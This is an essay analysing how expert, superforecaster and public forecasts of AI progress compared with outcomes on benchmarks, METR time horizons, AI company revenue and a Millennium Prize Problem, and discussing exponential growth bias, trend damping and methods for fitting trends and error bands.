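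The Hard section had 15 problems at the time, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. The best models had solved one problem each. The median expert therefore expected models to solve about two problems by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

The writer Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, gives a higher figure. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a 15-problem set. Both figures can be right, because the institute gave 33% only as a minimum. A second model, a repeat run or a newer set of problems could explain the difference, but it is unclear which.

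| Best score by end of 2025 | Problems solved, out of 15 | Signed error against the 2026 forecast | Pace ratio (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5 | +19 points | 2.4 |
| 53% | 8 | +39 points | 3.4 |

The ratios are minimums because they will rise if anyone improves on these scores before the end of 2026. The forecast was much too low by either figure. It is harder to tell how much the models had improved, because a model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

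The reader who gave the number of problems also argued that GPT-5.2 was less of an advance than its score suggested, because earlier models had already solved three problems between them and GPT-5.2 added only two. This is a reasonable point about ability, but it makes the forecast look worse. Those three problems were 20% of the set, and the median expert expected no single model to solve that many by the end of 2026. Hypermind's forecasters made much the same mistake on MMLU in 2022.

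On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd reports that the record score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A record can't fall, so the median expert forecast for 2030 is already at least 19 points too low, and AI reached 75% more than four years early.

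The experts' median forecast was a rise from 40% to 75% in about five years, an increase of 1.5 in log-odds. The record then rose by 3.2 in log-odds in around nine months.

Another group did far better on the same benchmark. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year, which Epoch AI found to be almost exactly right. Todd's LEAP forecast, made later in 2025, was 32% for the end of 2026, and he says he was more bullish than most of the panel. The LEAP panellists therefore seem to have expected lower scores than the AI Digest respondents, despite having more recent information. Expertise in AI, economics or policy evidently didn't make people familiar with how fast scores on this benchmark were rising.

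#### A miss that a better baseline reverses

One LEAP question that has passed its deadline was about the share of their work that people do with help from generative AI. Most panellists expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the outcome was 5.7%. That looks like another underestimate, by a factor of 1.4.

The organisers had told respondents that the starting value was 2%, a figure from an early version of an economics paper, so respondents who forecast 4% expected the share to double. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. If respondents had expected a doubling from 4.1%, they would have forecast 8.2%, and their error would have been in the opposite direction. The outcome falls inside the range for the starting value, so the data can't show whether the panel expected too little growth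 or too much.

### Forecasts that are still open

METR measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest such horizon by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

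That was already above the public's median forecast and about 20 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months to go. This doesn't yet prove the experts wrong, but they had expected the horizon to double about every seven months, and METR's published record doubled in under three weeks.

Much of that jump probably reflects an outdated baseline, as with Minerva in 2022. Anthropic had the model before METR published a measurement of it. A forecaster who started from 3.1 hours in early May and kept the experts' doubling time would have predicted about 6.6 hours for the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought the forecast was on track.

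Revenue is also ahead of the superforecasters' forecast. Their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 was $90 billion, and Todd reports that the total had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can fall, however, and companies can restate it. Axios reported in October that earlier figures for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September, so the total will very likely end the year above $90 billion. Todd's forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high.

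Other questions have come close to resolving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert saw a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the question's terms because Anthropic had already released the models. The panel's forecast may still prove too slow, but someone scoring it from headlines would have wrongly marked the question as resolved.

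In an earlier wave, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recounts that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means that the two were statistically indistinguishable, not that AI won. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's summary of the answers left out important nuance from the full report.

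### Why early results look one-sided

A forecast of a benchmark record can be proved too low as soon as the record passes it, but it can't be proved too high until its deadline. Suppose one panellist's forecast for the end of 2030 is 20 points too low and another's is 20 points too high. If the record passes the low forecast in 2027, anyone who counts the known errors that year will find one underestimate and no overestimates, though the two panellists were equally wrong.

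Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or later, and some are bold. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the superforecasters expected 8%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to double about once a year for six years to reach 20%. If the experts' forecast is far too high, we won't be able to confirm that until 2030.

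Todd's examples also come from one panellist's review of his own forecasts, in an essay arguing that people underestimated AI. He does include cases that point the other way. He thinks most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was also too fast, as events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Yet even that scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

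A systematic comparison of forecasts with outcomes would be better evidence than any list of examples. Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP partly to find out which experts are most accurate in the short run, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published an accuracy report yet. LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was mostly about the distant future. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists estimate quantities such as life expectancy in 2100 if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. Many of these estimates can't be scored for decades, and at least one of the two for each quantity can never be scored because its scenario won't occur.

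The panel has revised its views slightly upward. In the first wave and again nine months later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters are now more bullish than the experts on some questions. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030 and the public's is 2037.

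### Dates from AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical, so answers from those rounds are comparable, although most respondents differed from round to round.

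The best-known survey question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. In 2016, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The date had hardly moved by 2022, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave a preliminary figure of 2059, later revised to 2060. In 2023 it fell to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey only 14 months before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports at least a 50% chance of several narrower milestones by 2028.

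Such a shift is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because no one knows the true date. Unbiased forecasters should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, since they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. If the dates keep getting earlier, the forecasters are probably failing to allow for something. So far, forecasts for the all-tasks question have made one large move and one tiny one, which is too few to establish a pattern.

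IFLScience quotes the researchers as saying that respondents in 2023 expected 21 of 32 narrower milestones earlier than respondents in 2022 did. This is weak additional evidence, because 21 or more would move earlier about 5.5% of the time if each date were equally likely to move either way, and the milestones aren't independent. The movement seems to have continued in the 2024 round, since AI Impacts titled its page on that round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

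The milestones expected by 2028 included building a payment processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without help, and creating a song that people can't tell from a new one by a popular musician. By May 2026, a model could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, so the two software milestones will probably come early. The song is harder to judge because the result depends on the listeners and on how many attempts the model gets.

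### A famous unsolved problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. Human mathematicians had solved one of them when, in September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the computer-checked proof shows the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

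Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey, about 28 years earlier than forecast. No other forecast described here missed by as many years.

The LEAP experts were much closer, but still late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Bazir's news summary of the results puts the figure for 2030 at 20%. A straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2037, which is 11 years late.

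Part of the difference between 2054 and 2037 may come from the wording, since substantial help with a proof is easier to achieve than a full solution. The LEAP experts also answered after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the AI Impacts respondents answered seven months before that. The two results therefore don't show that LEAP's experts were better forecasters.

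A single event also doesn't show that 20% was a bad estimate, but the solution came more than four years before the forecast period ended. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at only about 4%. Todd put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 7%, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. This makes it much less likely that Navier–Stokes was a lucky exception. Almost everyone seems to have underestimated AI's progress in research mathematics, but some by much more than others. A quarter of the LEAP experts had put the chance of a solution by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter had put it below 30%. The median does not show this disagreement, which was about whether models that could answer hard questions with known answers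 could also discover something new.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this should happen no later than the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, however, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap was even wider in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164.

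The 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, which is too far to measure bias precisely. If machines become able to do everything in 2035, the survey's forecast will have been 12 years too late on the task question and 81 years too late on the occupation question. People may picture software improving when asked about tasks, and surgeons and plumbers when asked about occupations. Whatever the reason, respondents don't appear to have one firm date in mind.

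The form of the question also affects people's forecasts. For the all-tasks question, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a consistent view would give answers that fit the same curve in both formats, but people asked for the chance have tended to imply later dates than people asked for the year.

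To combine the formats, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. In 2023, the respondents who were given fixed periods gave no probability for any date after 2063, so the fitting method determines the rest of their curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement calls. It also combines the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, and finds a 20% chance that machines can do everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range gives a better idea of what the respondents said than the single year 2047.

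LEAP's questions have clearer rules, but they don't remove the problem. The panel forecast both the record time horizon by a given date and the date when the record would reach a given level. These forecasts should agree. Someone who sees an even chance of reaching eight hours by a certain year should also give eight hours as their median forecast for the record in that year. The median expert's forecast for 2026 implied a doubling time of seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours around September 2027, yet the median date for eight hours was 2030. To be consistent, the experts would have to expect the doubling time to lengthen to at least 29 months from the start of 2027. Some may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions separately.

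A few LEAP questions are about what other people will think. For one, forecasters estimated what percentage of panellists will say, at the end of 2030, that the world best matches a slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and later reworded the result. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Such a forecast can't be compared directly with an AI company leader's prediction.

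A reader checking a survey forecast can first see whether its deadline has passed. If it has, the forecast belongs in a count of errors in both directions. If a record has beaten the forecast before the deadline, the forecast was too low, but it should stay out of that count until the deadline, when forecasts that were too high can be counted too. If the quantity can still fall, or hasn't reached the forecast, the question is open. The reader can then look for a second question put to the same people about the same trend, and convert one answer into the form of the other. If the conversion moves the forecast date by more than the suspected error, as it does for questions about tasks and occupations, the survey can't show how biased its respondents are.

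## Why forecasters expect too little growth

Outdated baselines explain part of the error in AI forecasts, but people who start from an accurate baseline still tend to expect too little growth. AI Digest's respondents expected AI companies' revenue to double about every nine months, but it doubled about every five.

Psychologists have studied forecasts of growing quantities since the 1970s and have found two tendencies that could lead forecasters to expect too little growth. *Exponential growth bias* is an arithmetic mistake in which people underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. *Trend damping* is the habit of forecasting less growth than the past trend implies, which may be good judgement. Forecasters may also stay too close to the current value, misread low test scores, judge a task by how hard it feels, resist conclusions they dislike, or worry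 about looking foolish.

### Exponential growth bias

An index that rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the next four years will reach 22,026 in 1980 if it keeps growing at the same rate. Timmers and Wagenaar gave this example in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) and expected many readers to find the answer hard to believe. In an earlier experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), which Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

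A simple formula describes these answers. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people forecast as if the factor were

αe^(βb)

For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was 1 or slightly more. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone looking at the index above would expect it to grow by 22% a year instead of 172%, and would forecast about 400 for 1980. The pace ratio is 1/β, so it is 5 for numbers and 25 for graphs. Seeing more past values doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

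The same bias appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated case numbers for each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated growth by 45.7%. Ryan and Evers (2021) found that 77% of people's predictions of future cases were too low. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found the bias in a survey with incentives, so paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to remove it.

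These experiments measure intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics, whereas an AI forecaster can use a spreadsheet. Forecasters' errors on AI are also much smaller than the errors in these experiments. The AI Digest survey's pace ratios for benchmarks ranged from 0.7 to 1.9, and even the Hypermind crowd's first-year ratio on MATH was 3.9.

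Some forecasters compound growth correctly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, forecasts self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips. He starts from 0.27% at the end of 2024 and doubles it every year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The AI Digest respondents also seem to have compounded revenue correctly but chosen too low a growth rate.

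### Meikle's experiments on AI

Nathan Meikle, a business professor at the University of Kansas, has argued that exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI. His *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018) reports six online studies of Americans. In one, 455 people guessed, without calculating, how much a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% annual growth, 61% of the 20-year guesses were too low, which is barely distinguishable from chance. At 50% growth, 98% were too low. The deposit would have grown to $3,325, but the typical guess was around $40, which is what about 20% annual growth would produce.

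That study shows the bias clearly, but it isn't about AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks. Computers had already done four of them, including beating a professional at poker and identifying types of cancer. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people answered "never". Meikle treats this as support for exponential growth bias, but a simpler explanation is that people didn't know computers had already done these tasks. In that case they had an outdated baseline and may not have extrapolated anything.

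Contrary to another of Meikle's predictions, ordinary people expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. The median layperson gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040, while the median expert had said 2045. For a one-hour Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation, the dates were 2030 for laypeople and 2040 for experts. However, the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, so they knew less about recent progress.

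The last three studies are about motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. In one, 802 people estimated how far computers were behind or ahead of either humans or chimpanzees in intelligence, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years later. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with this implication was 4.29 for the comparison with humans and 4.54 for the comparison with chimpanzees. The gap was wider among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, with averages of 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

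In another study, 639 people rated statements about technology in 2060. Agreement averaged 3.66 when the statements mentioned bad consequences, such as mass unemployment, and about 4.15 when they mentioned good consequences or none. The lower agreement doesn't seem to result simply from adding a claim, because adding good consequences didn't reduce agreement. A further study, with 909 people, found no sign that dislike of the consequences made exponential growth bias worse.

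Meikle and Bryan Bonner later published two experiments on the same biases, summarised in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. People rejected unwelcome implications of growth rates even when they had predicted those rates themselves. The gaps in the 2018 studies are about half a point or less, and agreeing with a statement is different from forecasting a number. These results may help explain why the public resists the idea of superhuman AI, but they do little to explain why a paid forecaster would predict too low a mathematics score.

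### Trend damping

Damping affects straight-line trends as well as exponential ones, so a failure to compound can't be its only cause. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports three experiments designed to find the cause. Participants saw a graph of 50 past values and marked their forecasts for the next eight. In the first experiment, each person saw 20 graphs. On the steeper curves, their forecasts fell further below the trend the further ahead they looked. On curves that were levelling off, their forecasts rose above the trend, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy. They still damped the steep trends and anti-damped the shallow ones. Noisier data generally made both effects stronger.

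People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other graphs in the session were steep. They seemed to pull each forecast towards the growth they were used to seeing. To check whether this came only from seeing many graphs, Harvey and Reimers gave each participant in the third experiment a single graph. People still damped straight and accelerating trends, and showed weaker anti-damping on trends that were levelling off, so they must have brought their expectations from outside the laboratory.

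People's experience outside the laboratory can also affect how much they underestimate growth. In a 1983 study that Harvey and Reimers describe, Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of data showing exponential growth. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, underestimated it by much less.

Damping does not always appear when people extrapolate straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that their linear extrapolations were precise and largely unbiased. Differences in slope may explain the conflicting results, since damping in Harvey and Reimers's second experiment appeared only on the steeper lines.

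### Why damping is usually sensible

Harvey and Reimers think people damp trends because most growth in the real world fades. Populations, tumours and new technologies tend to follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off as they run into limits. Schonger and Sele (2021) likewise note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the usual examples of exponential growth have some ceiling.

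Statistical forecasting provides the best evidence for this view. A damped-trend forecast reduces the trend a little more with each step into the future:

forecast *h* steps ahead = current level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*)

When φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. When φ is 0.9, total future growth can't exceed nine steps of growth at the current rate, and when φ is 0.5, it can't exceed one.

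Forecasting researchers have tested this method in competitions on real data, mostly from business and economics. Harvey and Reimers report that damping improved longer-range forecasts for the 1,001 series in the first of these competitions, and that a comparison on 3,003 series in a later competition, M3, confirmed this. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Everette Gardner wrote that he knew of only one study in which another method had been more accurate. Gardner helped invent the damped trend and isn't a neutral judge, but the method also cut the investment in stock in a US Navy inventory system by 7%, or $30 million, compared with the previous method. Forecasts with an undamped trend consistently overestimated demand.

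When Gardner and a colleague let a computer choose the damping parameter φ for each of the 3,003 series, only about 12% kept a strong undamped trend. In roughly 40%, the best-fitting forecast had almost no trend. Gardner also cites Steven Schnaars's 1989 review of 30 years of forecasts for new technologies and markets, most of which were too high. So a forecaster who knows only that a trend is steep has good reason to expect it to slow.

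A forecaster may be right on average but badly wrong about AI, and Gardner acknowledges that the method may forecast too little growth in "strongly trending series". The recommended remedy is to estimate the damping parameter φ from the data, which gives a value close to 1 when the trend is strong and there is little noise. This works less well for AI benchmarks, because their histories are short and erratic, and the method damps such histories most. For example, the published record on MATH did not change for months and then rose by 43 points in a day.

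Even damping that looks mild greatly lowers forecasts of a fast exponential trend. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 3.1-hour time horizon that METR published in May 2026, assumes it doubles every seven months, and damps the trend in its logarithm with a monthly φ of 0.9. The forecast would never exceed about 7.6 hours.

Whether AI is an exception is still in dispute. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data might fit a curve other than an exponential. Over the following months, the longest time horizon METR had published at 80% success doubled. That is evidence against a slowdown in early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a later one, because an S-curve looks exponential at first.

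### The example of solar power

Solar power is a well-known case in which damping failed. In 2009, the International Energy Agency expected the world's solar capacity to grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016, about 14 years early. The agency's forecast implied that capacity would double around every six years, but it doubled about every two, so the pace ratio was 3.

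The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* attributes the repeated underestimates of solar to people's tendency to assume linear growth. But professional energy modellers understand compound growth, so it seems more likely that they expected growth to slow. They could have had sensible reasons, such as doubts about whether subsidies would last.

Solar is also a famous example because it grew so fast. In 2022, someone choosing a comparison for AI might just as well have picked carbon capture, which XPT forecasters greatly overestimated. Solar shows that experts can underestimate a visible trend for years, but not how often they do.

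### Anchors, scales and hard problems

*Anchoring* means starting from a number one has in mind and adjusting it too little. Anchoring on the latest value would produce ordinary damping. Harvey and Reimers argue that their results rule this out, because their participants' forecasts for shallow trends were above the trend line, which should never happen if people adjust too little. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) still explains damping by too little adjustment, though from the average of recent values.

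Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a broader kind of anchoring. It argues that forecasters who extrapolate from what AI does now leave out the tasks it can't do yet, and that most of the future economic gains will come from those tasks. This could explain low forecasts of AI's economic impact, but the argument applies less to benchmarks, where the tasks are fixed in advance.

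Low test scores may also mislead people because a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but in log-odds it equals a rise from 50% to 67%. If progress is steady in log-odds, someone who expects two more points every year will forecast far too little growth. The Hypermind crowd didn't make this mistake on MATH. Its median forecasts grew by about 50% to 70% a year, so it expected the gains in points to get larger. MATH was also only a few months old, so the forecasters had almost no past trend to damp or misread and had to judge how hard the problems were for a machine.

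People may make that judgement by asking how hard the problems feel to them. Mayland tried to guard against this when forecasting whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The problems had gone unsolved for about a century on average, but Mayland knew of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for computers, and vice versa. Mayland gave a 40% chance that it would happen by 2030, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters.

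The lower medians may partly reflect the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Mayland says recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem that humans had solved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028. Some forecasters may have expected solutions sooner than their answers suggest.

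Forecasters may publish a lower number than the trend line they privately believe, because a wild forecast that fails is more embarrassing than a cautious one that fails. Evidence for or against this explanation is thin. If fear of embarrassment were a major cause of low forecasts, forecasts should rise when people answer anonymously or earn money for accuracy. Hypermind paid for accuracy, and its forecasters still greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, though Steinhardt had thought their forecasts bold.

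### Matching the causes to the errors

Each cause should leave some trace in what forecasters write, and each has trouble with at least one result.

| Cause | What it looks like in written reasons | Result it doesn't explain well |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | The stated growth rate gives a higher number than the forecast | Revenue forecasts that were too low but matched the stated rates |
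| Trend damping | "Growth will slow down" | The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was too high |
| Anchoring on the current value | A small adjustment to the latest figure, with no growth rate | Forecasts of public concern, which were too high |
| Reading scores on the wrong scale | A fixed number of points per year from a score near 0% | The Hypermind crowd's accelerating forecast for MATH |
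| Felt difficulty | "People need years to learn this" | Low forecasts of revenue and training costs |
| Dislike of the conclusion | Objections to the consequences instead of the trend | Low forecasts on harmless mathematics tests |
| Fear of looking foolish | "The trend says 90%, but that sounds absurd" | Large misses in contests that paid for accuracy |

Harvey and Reimers's version of damping fits the widest range of results. If people pull every forecast towards a typical rate of growth, their forecasts will be too low for fast trends and too high for slow ones. Forecasts were too low for MATH and AI revenue, and too high for robustness to altered images, public concern about technology and carbon capture. Exponential growth bias does not apply to the last three, because none of them grew quickly.

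This pattern would also appear if forecasters had no bias. Someone who can't tell which of ten trends will grow quickly may sensibly forecast moderate growth for each. Those forecasts will be too low for the fast trends and too high for the slow ones. A fair test would sort the trends by how steep they were when people made their forecasts, but the contests had too few questions for that.

Whether specialists should make smaller errors also depends on the cause. If the cause is exponential growth bias, they should have little advantage, since the review protocol *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education. If damping comes from experience, AI specialists should damp less, as the Israelis did with food prices. Specialists should also be less likely to use an outdated baseline or to confuse what is hard for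 people with what is hard for machines.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise makes these forecasts more accurate. Experts beat superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, but general optimism may explain this just as well as greater knowledge. On FrontierMath, LEAP's experts did worse than AI Digest's readers. This may be because closely following a particular trend matters more than general expertise, but the two groups also made their forecasts at different times and for different dates.

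A forecaster who anchors, one who expects a slowdown and one who fears ridicule could all give the same number, so it's often impossible to identify the cause from the number alone. Written reasons help, but few of AI Digest's respondents explained their revenue forecasts, and the reasons people give can be misleading. Mayland told an interviewer that regulations and physical barriers would slow self-driving cars, but forecast that the yearly doubling would continue.

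A reader can diagnose a forecast by working out the growth rate for each period from the starting value and the forecasts for at least two later dates, using log-odds for test scores. If the forecaster states a growth rate and the numbers fall short of it, the arithmetic is wrong. If the numbers match a stated rate that is lower than the past one, the reader can look for a named limit, such as a score near its ceiling or a budget that can't keep doubling, and check it against the facts. If the forecaster gives no reason for the slowdown, it is probably habit. If the forecast continues the past rate, none of these biases explains a low result, but the starting value may be wrong or the trend may have sped up.

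## Fitting a trend and choosing its slope

Continuing the past trend is the simplest way to avoid underestimating growth, and the typical XPT participant did no better than this rule. But to apply it, a forecaster has to choose a scale, a starting value, how much history to fit and how wide an error band to draw, and decide whether the trend has recently become steeper. With METR's time-horizon data, changing only the amount of history fitted can change a one-year forecast more than fourfold.

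### Choosing the scale

A straight line is a sensible forecast only on a scale where past progress was roughly linear. This is usually a log-odds scale for test scores and a logarithmic scale for quantities with no ceiling.

Even then, equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that judging whether AI is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount. AI capability has no such scale, because every available measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it. This matters little for a forecast of the measured quantity itself, but it matters more when someone concludes from a steeper line that AI in general is improving faster.

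METR's time horizon is an attempt at a scale that doesn't run out as models improve. Scores on a single benchmark can't be forecast far ahead, as *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the models of later years. Human working time can cover easy and hard tasks alike. METR gives each model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

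probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of *h* against model release date.

However, equal proportional increases in human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

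The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in that period may come from the scale. But the horizon then rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months, so the easy stretch can't explain all of the rapid growth.

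### The line and its error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a simple forecasting method and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost, *y*, follows a random walk with drift:

*y*(now) = *y*(one step ago) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average change per step, and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. The forecast for τ steps ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average past change.

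In an ordinary regression, an unusually good year has no effect on the next one, because the quantity returns to the line. In a random walk, the gain stays and later gains build on it. Shocks therefore accumulate, and the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. With *m* past steps to learn from,

variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term, *K*²τ, comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the drift as an average of *m* steps, which has variance *K*²/*m*. An error in the slope produces a forecast error proportional to the forecast's length, so the variance from this source grows with τ².

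Suppose a quantity's yearly growth typically differs from its average by half a doubling, so *K* is 0.5. With six years of data, an 80% band one year ahead runs from the forecast divided by 1.6 to the forecast multiplied by 1.6. Four years ahead, the factor is 3.1. With only two years of data, the factors are 1.7 for one year ahead and 4.7 for four, so a short history widens the band much more in the longer forecast. These factors apply when *K* is known, and a forecaster who has to estimate it from a few points needs a wider band.

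Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what followed. The formula described the forecast errors well once they also allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. The tests included technologies whose trends had broken. However, they covered costs, and a value of *K* estimated from solar panels is of little use for forecasting AI benchmarks.

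Changing the horizontal axis doesn't provide much of a check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was too high, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount, so forecasts that agree may share the same error.

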